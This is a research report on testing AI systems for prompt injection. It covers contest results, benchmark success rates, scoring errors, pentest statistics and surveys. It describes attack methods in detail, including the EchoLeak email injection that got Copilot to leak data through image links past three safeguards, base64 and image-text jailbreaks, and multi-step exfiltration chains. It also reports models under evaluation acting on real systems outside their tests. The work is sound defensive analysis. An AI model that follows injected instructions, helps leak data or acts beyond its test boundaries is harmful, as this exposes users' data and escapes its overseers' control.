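The experiment gives companies a reason to use both human testers and automated programs. One skilled person does about as well as one run of a good program. A large, varied crowd finds weaknesses that the program misses. Companies can run a program every night, but few can recruit a crowd for every new version of a product.

In the contest, attacks sometimes succeeded more often against a model with a filter than without one. With PromptGuard, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. With Protect AI's filter, 32.5% succeeded against the same model in its reasoning mode, compared with 12.8% without it. The filters are unlikely to have made the models easier to hijack. Contestants didn't know which systems had a defence, differed greatly in skill, and chose their own targets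 and how often to submit. The scoring also rewarded short attacks, so someone who had found a working text had a reason to trim it and submit it again, which added further successes. The success rates therefore reflect the contestants' choices as well as the strength of the defences.

### Large public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs the largest contests of this kind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which members of the public competed for prize money by trying to make AI agents break their rules. In one example, a user persuaded an AI medical assistant over several turns to look up and disclose another patient's records.

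*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that Gray Swan designed with AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute. This time the attacker controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email, a web page or a code comment. An injection succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply showed no sign that anything was wrong. In one scenario, the attacker had to make an assistant mark an email about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary it gave its user.

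The contest drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against each model, including the more resistant ones, accumulated at a roughly steady pace throughout the contest.

Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. The 0.5% rate includes attempts by beginners, so it would be the right figure for a retailer worried about a random amateur. If attackers share whatever works, the 13 scenarios out of 37 would be more relevant. One person's discovery can be reused widely. A single participant wrote 63 nearly identical injections that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

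Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. The choice of attacks in a static test set can therefore decide the result. Opus 4.5 would have had a perfect score on a set collected by attacking only Qwen3, even though dozens of attacks were already known to work on it.

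Many attacks also failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model they had originally worked against. Failing to reproduce a reported injection on the first try is therefore not a good reason for developers to dismiss it.

Unlike most outside attackers, contest participants could read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. But the bound covers only attacks that stay hidden, a requirement that real attackers don't always face. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly double its official rate, which excludes attempts where its reply didn't meet the contest's other criteria. A retailer that pays a false £400 refund loses the money even if the assistant mentions the payment in its reply.

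Most of the models also ran with their reasoning mode switched off, to make the comparison fair. In a small check on one model, Kimi K2, the transferred attacks worked 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without, so the reported success rates may be a little high for models that people normally use with reasoning on.

A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it resisted hijacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score about the same on a standard test of graduate-level science, but participants hijacked Gemini nearly twice as often. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that comparative tests can help organisations choose between models for this kind of work.

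### How current models fare

AI companies now publish the success rates of prompt-injection attacks in system cards, the test reports they release with their models. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, for robustness to prompt injection and several kinds of misuse. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the main comparison, which uses a benchmark of indirect injections. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

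The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%, only slightly better than the older GPT-5.5 at 20.8%.

Earlier models did much worse on earlier tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. VentureBeat reports that success rates against Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, depended heavily on what the agent was doing. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

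| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
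| Claude Mythos 5 | Indirect injection benchmark | – | 2.6% within 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Indirect injection benchmark | – | 5.9% within 15 |
| Muse Spark | Indirect injection benchmark | – | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection benchmark | – | 20.0% within 15 |

Only rows that share a test are comparable. The fall from 63% for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% for Opus 5 reflects a better model, but also a different set of attacks and far fewer attempts.

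The figures for repeated attempts also show that attempts are far from independent. If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would get through within 100 attempts more than 99% of the time. The actual rate was 63%. Some attacks seem to have almost no chance of working in a given situation, while others have a good chance. Nobody can therefore calculate the success rate against Opus 5 within 1,000 attempts from the rate within 15.

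OpenAI tests its models differently, using an automated attacker it trained, called GPT-Red, and measuring how often that attacker's injections succeed. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, did slightly better on indirect attacks, failing on 3.32% and 2.94%. Yet Schneier on Security reports that on the benchmark in Anthropic's system card, the other GPT-5.6 models were less robust than Sol. A customer choosing between these models would therefore reach a different conclusion depending on the test.

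OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, which began to reach customers in September 2026, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long sessions. Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't establish resistance to injections in an email or a web page, as Sol's results suggest, since it resisted direct attacks far better than indirect ones.

### Whether the lower rates survive adaptive attack

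Anthropic's benchmark figures don't settle this, because they come from a static test set. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, describes the benchmark as 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. The attacks are harder than those in the benchmark it replaced, on which the Claude models had come close to a perfect score. But the experiments with GPT-5 Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed how misleading a low attack success rate on a static test can be.

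Models may also have learned to resist this particular style of attack. Gray Swan gives each AI company the contest attacks that targeted its own models so that the company can make those models more robust. Training on known attacks is sensible because real attackers reuse them, but it can lower the score on related tests by more than it lowers the chance that a new attack will work.

GPT-Red is closer to an adaptive attacker, because it generated attacks and learned from those that succeeded. OpenAI's 3.77% therefore comes from a more demanding kind of test. However, OpenAI built both the attacker and the model under attack, and an outsider may try attacks that GPT-Red did not generate.

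*When the Spec Sheet Lies*, an independent study published late in 2026, tested injections on models that process compliance documents, a setting far from the usual benchmarks. The attacks succeeded an average of 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 55.8% against GPT-4o and between 84% and 90% against three small open models. Four kinds of attack had success rates of only 0% to 5% against Sonnet 5, so at least one other kind must have worked considerably more often to bring the average to 10.7%. That average was also higher than the 5.9% that attackers achieved with 15 attempts on Anthropic's benchmark. The researchers wrote the documents themselves, so the rates may differ for real ones.

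The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the most optimistic result, that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample with one attempt each, the rule of three would put the true attack success rate below about 2.3%, but an attacker's next injection may not resemble any of those tested.

The differences between models look reliable. Claude models resisted attacks best in Gray Swan's contest and when Dziemian and colleagues reran its attacks, and later Claude models did best again on the newer benchmark and on the compliance documents. The exact rates are much less certain, because the attack success rate rose steeply in both experiments that added adaptive attacks to a static test. A company that plans around 0.2% is assuming that its own system won't see a similar rise.

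### Errors in scoring

Every rate above also depends on who or what decided whether an attack had worked. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for injection attacks on agents, counted 19.6% of runs as compromised when a language model judged them and 15.4% when a programmed check did. The model's figure is about a quarter higher, although the agents' behaviour was the same. A programmed check looks for a particular action and can miss an unexpected variant of it, while a model can mistake a suspicious reply for a successful attack.

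False alarms distort the lowest attack success rates most. If a judge as accurate as that of Lempinen and colleagues wrongly flagged 8% of failed attacks as successful, the measured success rate would be 8% even for a model that resisted every attack. That is 40 times the 0.2% published for Opus 5.

Automated attackers make this problem worse because they optimise for whatever the judge scores highly. Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, a defence meant to stop injected text from dictating the model's answer, and their program raised its score by repeating a phrase many times. Models tend to echo repeated text, so the high score did not measure whether the defence worked. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand for such tricks. In their contest, AgentDojo's automatic check also sometimes failed, and people ruled on the appeals. Appeals mostly correct successes wrongly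 marked as failures, since contestants have little reason to challenge a result in their favour.

Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check the agent's action in most scenarios, and a model to rate the reply from 0 to 10. A reply had to score above 7 on every criterion. They based this threshold on experience with earlier contests and did not test it on the new data. A different threshold would have changed all the published rates, though perhaps not the order of the models.

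Testers can also test the judge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of a coding model checked the automated graders they used in training. For one group of tasks, a correct solution had to pass all five times it was graded, and a script that did nothing had to fail all five times. The developers then had an adversarial agent try to get full marks with inadequate work, and threw out every task on which it succeeded. Someone testing the refund assistant could similarly give the judge transcripts of known successes and failures before trusting it with new ones.

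### From a success rate to a risk

Even a perfectly scored experiment measures only what happens once somebody attacks. Suppose an injection works on the refund assistant 0.2% of the time. The retailer should expect one false refund every ten years if it receives 50 hostile emails a year, and about 100 a year if it receives 50,000. Laboratory tests can't measure the number of hostile emails, because it depends on how many criminals know about the assistant and what they can earn from it. TechRepublic makes the same point about OpenAI's percentages, which describe attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in a working product.

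The harm from each success varies just as widely. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger, to running a malicious program, to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand. The 57% average counted them all equally. Stealing a large amount of data seldom worked, but CAISI warns against ignoring it, because one success would do so much damage. The malicious program was even more worrying, because it often worked and would let an attacker use ordinary methods to attack the rest of the user's computer.

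## What penetration tests and incidents show about deployed systems

Penetration testers attack AI systems that companies have built, with their own databases, permissions and surrounding code. Their reports show which weaknesses turn up in practice and how many of them the developers fix. The reports can't show how often criminals attack, but a few published cases give some idea of what a real attack would involve.

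### The largest set of test results

The largest body of results comes from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests. Cobalt anonymises its test records, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analyses them. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Testers rated 32% of their findings in AI applications as high-risk, compared with 12% of findings across all tests. Organisations had fixed 38% of the high-risk AI findings, the lowest resolution rate for any type of test. The rate was 21% in Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025).

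| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Ten years | Five years |
| Number of tests | More than 16,000 | More than 16,500 |
| High-risk share of all findings | 13% | 12% |
| High-risk share of AI findings | 32% | 32% |
| High-risk AI findings fixed | 21% | 38% |
| Average time to fix those findings | 19 days | 36 days |

The 32% is a share of findings, so it doesn't show that AI applications have more serious flaws than other software. If testers report 25 weaknesses in a website, 3 of them high-risk, and 6 in a chatbot, 2 of them high-risk, the high-risk share is 12% for the website and 33% for the chatbot, even though the website has more high-risk flaws. Reports on websites may list more trivial problems. Cobalt's press release *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025) confuses the share of findings with the share of tests, giving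 32% as the share of AI tests that found something serious.

The evidence about AI may also be much thinner than the total of 16,500 tests suggests. In Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026), prompt injection accounts for 37.6% of the AI findings, unsafe handling of the model's output for 10.2%, disclosure of sensitive information for 6.2% and excessive permissions for 4%. The report also gives each type a severity percentage, apparently the share that testers rated high-risk. All these percentages would fit a total of just 402 findings, though they would fit larger totals too. If the total is that small, the 38% resolution rate means about 50 fixes out of 130, and the 50% severity for stolen models and insecure plug-ins could be one serious finding out of two.

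Cobalt argues that novelty can't explain the high-risk share, because the share was the same in both years. But the company began testing language-model applications in 2022, according to Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), and both editions seem to pool several years of results. If so, many of the same tests would be in both editions, and the two percentages would be close even if the latest year's results had been quite different.

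The closest comparison for the 38% is the 77.3% that Cobalt reports for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. By that comparison, organisations fix high-risk findings in AI applications about half as often as those in APIs. Two other figures in the 2026 edition are less comparable. The 52% resolution rate for all findings includes minor ones that developers may reasonably ignore. The typical organisation fixes 86% of its high-risk findings, but that figure counts each organisation once, whereas the 38% counts each finding once, so organisations with long lists of open findings pull the 38% down.

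### Why fixes became both slower and more common

The average time to fix a high-risk AI finding rose from 19 days to 36, while the resolution rate also rose. Cobalt's 2025 report on AI applications and *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) call this average a mean, but Cobalt's 2026 article calls it a median. A few very slow fixes can raise a mean a lot but would hardly change a median.

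Either way, the average covers only findings that somebody has fixed, as Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) explains. This is how both numbers can rise without anybody working more slowly. Take 100 high-risk findings. In the first year developers fix 21 of them, in 19 days on average. In the second year they fix 21 similar ones just as quickly, and also fix 17 harder ones that they would previously have left alone. If the overall mean is now 36 days, the 17 harder fixes took an average of 57 days:

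(38 × 36 − 21 × 19) / 17 = 57

Cobalt thinks teams dealt only with the easy problems in 2025 and have since moved on to those that require a new design, further training or help from a supplier. That is plausible, but other explanations fit the same two numbers. Developers may have become slower at everything because they have more AI applications to look after. The average may also include old findings. A weakness reported in early 2024 and fixed in late 2025 would add more than a year and a half to the total.

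Comparing the same type of finding from year to year would help to separate these explanations. So would measuring the half-life, which is the time it takes to fix half of all findings, including those still open. For high-risk findings of every kind, the half-life was 10 days at the fastest tenth of organisations and 249 days at the slowest tenth. On a simple count, 62% of high-risk AI findings remain open, so they haven't reached their half-life. The median organisation takes 39 days over high-risk findings in general, according to Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026), so although some AI findings are probably too recent to have been fixed, this is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

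### What a resolved finding means

A finding can stay open because nobody knows how to fix it. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's chief technology officer attributes the low resolution rate of 38% largely to flaws inside models, which customers often can't correct themselves. If he is right, the rate reflects the state of the technology as much as the diligence of the people using it.

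The rate also depends on what testers accept as a fix, especially for prompt injection, which is now the largest category. If the retailer enforces the £50 limit in the payment code but leaves the refund assistant's model as easy to fool as before, some testers would close the finding and others would leave it open. A less careful tester might close it just because the original email no longer works when retested.

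The high-risk label also depends on the testers' judgement. They have seen decades of attacks using SQL injection and can estimate how likely another one is, but they have much less experience of what criminals do with AI systems. The categories also mix very different harms. Cobalt describes two cases that both count as prompt injection. In one, testers got an AI tutor for schoolchildren to discuss human reproduction, and in the other, they got a bank-fraud detector to reveal personal details from its data.

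All these organisations bought tests from one company, Cobalt. They may be more careful than average, or they may have bought tests because a customer or regulator demanded them, so the direction of any bias in the sample is unknown. Cobalt also benefits commercially from alarming figures and from evidence that more testing works. It reports that organisations with a continuous testing programme are 4.5 times as likely to fix critical findings within three days as those that test occasionally or for compliance. But organisations with more staff and better management would probably both test continuously and fix findings faster, so this doesn't show that continuous testing causes faster fixes. Cyentia's independent analysis guards against arithmetic errors, but it can't correct for the choice of customers or the ratings.

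The types of finding are probably more informative than the rates. The most common weakness that Cobalt's testers found in AI applications in 2024 was SQL injection, at 19.4% of findings. A company that tested only the models that year would have missed it. Prompt injection came third, at 11.5%, followed by stored cross-site scripting, an old web flaw in which an attacker saves a script on a site and it runs in other visitors' browsers. The later rise of prompt injection to 37.6% may mean that products changed, that testers learned to look for it, or that Cobalt sorted its findings differently.

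Two of Cobalt's cases from financial companies show how varied the work is. In one, a tester sent a fraud-detection system so many demanding queries that other users could not use it. The remedy was a limit on the number of requests, a standard measure in web development. In the other, a tool for analysing financial data refused direct requests for restricted information, but the tester obtained it through a series of intermediate steps. Testing with a fixed list of single questions would have produced only refusals.

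### What security staff report

Cobalt also commissions a yearly survey of about 450 security professionals, half of them leaders and half practitioners. In 2026, 19% said their organisation had had a security incident involving AI in the past year. Another 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer, so the true share in this sample could be between 19% and 56%.

Of the 19% who reported an incident (roughly 85 people), 44% mentioned "shadow AI", meaning employees' use of AI tools without approval. 41% mentioned data or model poisoning, 41% unsafe handling of model output, 35% supply chain problems, and 34% prompt injection. Prompt injection therefore ranks first among testers' findings but fifth among reported incidents, perhaps because attackers rarely use it yet or because victims don't notice it. The high figure for poisoning is surprising because poisoned data is hard to detect,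 and the survey didn't check any of the answers. Product testing can't detect shadow AI, the most common answer. For example, a penetration test of the refund assistant would not reveal that someone in marketing pastes customer records into a public chatbot.

Cobalt's 2025 figures on how many firms test their AI applications are inconsistent. In a press release, Cobalt said that 95% of firms had run penetration tests on their language-model applications in the past year. In its report on AI applications, it said that 66% test such products regularly. Both could be true if many firms had tested once and stopped. But a heading in that report gives the share that test regularly as only one-third, which is actually the share that don't.

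In Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026), 60% of respondents said they needed better ways to test language models, but only 42% planned to do more human-led testing. The share who felt equipped to deal with the security of AI fell from 64% to 51% in a year, and the share who wanted a "strategic pause" to improve their defences rose from 48% to 61%. Meanwhile, 97% said they were adding AI to their own products. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* that 86% deploy suppliers' tools without proof of security testing.

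Survey answers also depend on the respondent's role. Among top executives, 57% said their organisation consistently fixed findings within its own deadlines, compared with only 15% of practitioners, who do the fixing.

### Microsoft's tests of its own products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how testers find weaknesses in AI products, which is hard to tell from Cobalt's percentages. The paper comes from Microsoft's AI red team, which by October 2024 had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Its red teaming is broader than security testing because the team also looks for harmful content and plays ordinary users who run into trouble by accident.

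The team starts with the harm that a product could do and works backwards to the attacks that might cause it. A fixed list of attacks for every product would miss differences in how the products are used and what their models can do. The same model is far more dangerous when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write a story. Attackers can also hide instructions in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. A large model may decode and follow them, but a small one may not understand them, which would make testing it with encoded attacks a waste of time.

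Simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones. Much academic research uses gradients to calculate the most effective change to an input, which takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model. Microsoft's testers succeeded with much cruder methods. For example, one model that accepted text and images usually refused to help with illegal activities when they asked in text, but often complied when they wrote the same request across a picture.

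The testers' most effective attacks combined several weaknesses. In one operation, they wrote prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions in the product's code. They then planted an injection that made the model write a script calling those functions. The system ran the script, which sent out users' private data. No single step would have done much damage, and a test of the model alone would have ended well before the data was leaked.

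Microsoft's team built PyRIT, a tool that generates and sends attacks automatically, partly because the team had too many products to test by hand and partly because testers must repeat an attack to see how often it works. The team still relies on people to decide which harms matter and to invent attacks on whole systems. It also found that models could detect simple problems, such as hate speech in an answer, but were less reliable at assessing answers about medicine or cyber security, so it called in specialists.

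One of the five cases in the report involved a flaw in conventional software rather than a trick on a model. An AI service for processing video included an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used free program for handling video files. This version had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker make a server send requests that the attacker couldn't send directly. The testers scanned the service, uploaded a specially written video playlist file, and checked the replies for details of internal systems that outsiders should not be able to reach. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access.

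A scanner that checks a product's components against a public list of known flaws could have found the outdated version in minutes, while thousands of hostile prompts would not have found it. The flaw was also easier to fix than most flaws in models, because a corrected version of the component already existed. Isolating the component would limit the damage if someone found another flaw in it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a second ordinary weakness, which other researchers found in GPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot. The services encrypted their answers but sent them one token at a time, so an eavesdropper could see the length of each token and reconstruct much of the text. The flaw was in how the services transmitted data, not in the model, and only a change to the transmission could fix it.

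The team aims to make an attack cost more than it is worth, through repeated rounds of attack and repair. It doesn't expect anyone to make AI systems completely secure. Bullwinkel and colleagues predict that layers of defence will largely contain prompt injection without eliminating it, as they have with buffer overflows. David C is less hopeful about a fix inside the model, but his practical advice is similar.

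Microsoft chose which cases to include in this report on its own products. The report doesn't give the number of flaws the team found, the number that were in ordinary software, or the number that the product teams fixed. It is good evidence that certain attacks work on real products, but it provides no evidence about how common the underlying weaknesses are.

### EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

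Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal that information by sending a single email. The victim didn't have to click on anything or even open the message. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public reports.

The attacker's email looked like a normal business request but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, its search retrieved the email along with internal documents. Copilot followed the instructions, picked out sensitive details, and put them into the web address of an image in its answer. To display the image, the employee's program requested that address, which sent the details to the attacker. The attacker had also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, so the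 employee might see only a broken image.

The attack got past each of the safeguards Microsoft had in place. The last column of the table is a judgement about which tests could have exposed the problem.

| Safeguard | How the attack got past it | Test that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email read like a request to a person | Many rewordings, revised after each failure |
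| A filter that removes outside links from answers | The link used a second notation that the filter didn't recognise | Every permitted way of writing a link, fed straight to the filter |
| A rule that images may load only from approved addresses | An approved Microsoft Teams service fetched the attacker's address on request | A check of whether any approved service will fetch outside addresses |

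Only the classifier test requires knowledge of language models. The other two are ordinary software tests, and testers could run them without the model by passing their own hostile answers to the surrounding code. Someone who trusted Copilot to write only harmless links would have had little reason to try unusual ones.

A test of the whole chain would have been the most convincing. The tester would put an invented secret in a trial mailbox, send hostile emails to it, ask Copilot everyday questions, and watch all outgoing traffic for the secret. This would also avoid the oracle problem, because the tester would only have to check whether the secret appeared in that traffic.

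Such tests are easy to design in hindsight, but a similar flaw in the same product was already known. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the earlier flaw, which a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed in July. There too, an email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, although the victim had to click on it. A regression test that only replayed the original email would probably have missed the 2025 flaw. A test for the general pattern, in which mailbox data ends up in a web address, would have had a much better chance of catching it.

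Microsoft finished its repair in May 2025, about four months after the discovery, and published an advisory in June. It made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, the company began removing embedded images and the second kind of link from outside content, and reportedly gave customers a way to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. These changes close the routes by which data escaped, but they don't improve the model's ability to distinguish instructions from quoted text.

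Reddy and Gujral suggest that marking outside text as untrusted could have blocked the attack. Experiments by Nasr and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because spotlighting, which marks text in this way, did almost nothing to protect Gemini 2.5 Pro from adaptive attacks. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, so their table of which defences would stop which steps contains reasoned guesses. They also propose restricting Copilot to internal sources unless the user asks for others, which is a more plausible defence because ordinary code can enforce it.

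They also call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, which is true only in the sense that researchers demonstrated it on a working product. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft knew of no attack on customers, and that Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 ("critical") while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 ("high"). Both used the same version of the same public formula. If two expert bodies can differ this much about one well-documented flaw, the severity ratings behind Cobalt's 32% must also involve a good deal of judgement.

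A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users connected it to their Gmail accounts. Attackers could hide instructions in an email for the agent to find sensitive information, add it to a web address and visit that address. The request left from the provider's servers, not the user's computer, so a company monitoring its own network might have seen nothing. Its testers could not have used the outgoing-traffic check unless they controlled the receiving website. The provider received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August. Again, there was no sign of a campaign against real users.

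### Tests that escape their boundaries

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had acted on real computer systems outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute reported related behaviour inside a simulation, where a model attacked targets that its task didn't include. Most of these cases came from capability evaluations, which measure how well a model can carry out an attack, rather than security tests of a product. A model told to break into something and given the tools to do it is more likely to cause damage than a product such as a shop's refund assistant.

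Ordinary security tools can also hit the wrong target, usually because somebody typed the wrong address, but a scanner doesn't look for a new target when it gets stuck. An agent chooses its own next step, and it may leave the test environment by taking one that its testers never considered. Testers therefore can't rely on an instruction to stay within bounds, for the same reason that the retailer can't rely on an instruction to refund no more than £50.

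Network restrictions and permissions have to keep the agent inside the test environment. If the retailer tests its refund assistant with hostile emails, the test copy should have invented customers, a payment system that moves no money, passwords that work nowhere else, and no route to the internet. Approved exceptions need particular care because an agent could get out through any approved service that forwards requests. In EchoLeak, the data left through a service on Microsoft's list of trusted addresses. Before the test, someone can try every available route from inside the environment to an outside machine. During the test, a monitor outside the agent's control should record any attempt to connect outside the environment and stop the run.

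Replacing real services with simulated ones makes the test safer but less realistic. An assistant that can reach only simulated websites may never encounter a page that would hijack it in real use, and testers have to build good enough imitations of the services they have removed. They might reasonably allow a product with few permissions limited access to real services at the end of testing, but if a model's task is to break into computers, a mistake in isolating it could harm people who never agreed to take part.

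## Surveys of how many organisations test their AI systems

Cobalt's records cover only organisations that paid for a test, so surveys are needed to estimate how many organisations leave their AI systems untested. Published estimates range from 6% to 66%, and much of that spread comes from differences in who answered and what they were asked.

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the most careful survey, the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which covers businesses of every size and included a section on AI for the first time. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) was a smaller study of firms that already used AI or planned to. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) draws on a worldwide survey whose respondents include chief executives and heads of security.

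The other two surveys come from companies that sell security products. HackerOne (2026) surveyed security leaders at large companies. Kiteworks surveyed security, IT and risk leaders in ten industries, and its results for education appear in THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot*.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | Question | Result | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, 2025/2026 | Random sample of 2,112 UK businesses, August to December 2025 | Whether the business has "specific cyber security practices or processes" for the risks of using AI | 24% yes, among the 31% that use, are adopting or are considering AI | Government department that uses the results to make policy |
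| DSIT, 2024 | 239 UK businesses already using AI, in selected sectors, January and February 2024 | Whether it has such practices "explicitly regarding the AI technology you deploy" | 40% yes, 47% no, 13% unsure | The same |
| World Economic Forum | Organisations worldwide, some with over 100,000 staff, for a report of January 2026 | Whether it has a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them | 64% yes (40% periodically, 24% once), up from 37% a year earlier | Sells no security tests; its members are mostly large companies |
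| HackerOne | 303 security leaders at organisations with revenue of at least $250 million, in six countries, January and February 2026 | What share of its AI systems it formally tests | 66% test at least 61% of their systems | Sells AI red teaming and other security testing |
| Kiteworks, as reported by THE Journal | 225 security, IT and risk leaders in ten industries, for a 2026 forecast | Whether it has red-teamed its AI | 6% of education organisations | Sells data-security software |

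### Who answered

The surveys don't even agree on how many organisations use AI. Tenable's *AI Adoption Outpaces Security*, from a seller of security software, puts the share adopting AI at 89%, with 55% already using it in production and 34% running pilots. The comparable figure from DSIT is 25%, made up of 21% of UK businesses that have adopted some AI tools and 4% that are in the process. (Another 6% are actively considering it, which brings the total to 31%.)

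According to the questionnaire in DSIT's technical report, interviewers asked about any AI tool, at any level and for any task, and could mention ChatGPT as an example. A narrow definition of AI therefore doesn't explain the low British figure. Company size explains part of the difference. Micro businesses, with fewer than ten staff, make up 81% of UK businesses that employ anyone, and small businesses, with 10 to 49, make up another 16%. Among businesses with at least 250 staff, 45% have adopted some AI.

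DSIT's results give every business equal weight, whether it is a two-person firm that drafts letters with ChatGPT or a bank with an AI fraud detector. HackerOne left out organisations with revenue under $250 million. The World Economic Forum counts an employer with 1,000 staff as small, although DSIT would call it large. A government that wants to know how many businesses need help should count them all equally. Focusing on large companies also makes sense, because they probably run most of the AI systems that could harm many people at once.

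DSIT's report doesn't break the 24% down by company size. The best evidence on size comes from the 2024 survey, in which 31% of micro businesses using AI had AI-specific practices, compared with 40% of all AI users. That survey deliberately included more medium and large businesses than a random sample would have, and DSIT didn't weight the results to correct for this, so the 40% is probably too high for UK businesses in general.

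Survey answers also depend on the respondent's job. DSIT asked to speak to the person most responsible for cyber security. In micro businesses this was often the chief executive (22%) or the owner (16%), and only 3% of respondents had an IT role. In large businesses 39% were IT directors or other IT staff. The person responsible doesn't always know the answer. For example, 22% of businesses couldn't say whether they had insurance against cyber attacks. Some respondents will also be unaware that their colleagues use AI. Even among HackerOne's respondents, who help to track, manage or test their organisation's AI systems, only 55% said they fully tracked unapproved use.

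HackerOne's respondents are better informed, but they were assessing work they were at least partly responsible for. DSIT warns that people tend to give flattering answers about cyber security. Likewise, executives in Cobalt's survey were far more positive than practitioners about how promptly their organisations fixed findings.

### A practice, a process and a test

Suppose the retailer with the refund assistant bans staff from pasting customer records into chatbots and has done nothing else about AI. It can truthfully answer yes to DSIT's question. If it also sent the model's supplier a security questionnaire before signing the contract, it can probably answer yes to the World Economic Forum's. If one of its developers then spends an afternoon running a static test set against the assistant, and the assistant is its only AI system, the retailer formally tests 100% of its AI systems and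 would count towards HackerOne's 66% if it were big enough. The experiments by Nasr and colleagues showed that a clean result on such a test set can be very weak evidence of security.

In 2024 DSIT asked businesses what their AI practices actually were. The question went to 150 firms that had such practices or intended to introduce them:

| Practice | Share of the 150 firms |
|---|---|
| Firewalls for AI | 27% |
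| Making sure personal data doesn't reach third parties | 19% |
| An external provider | 9% |
| Logins and passwords | 7% |
| Policies on use | 7% |
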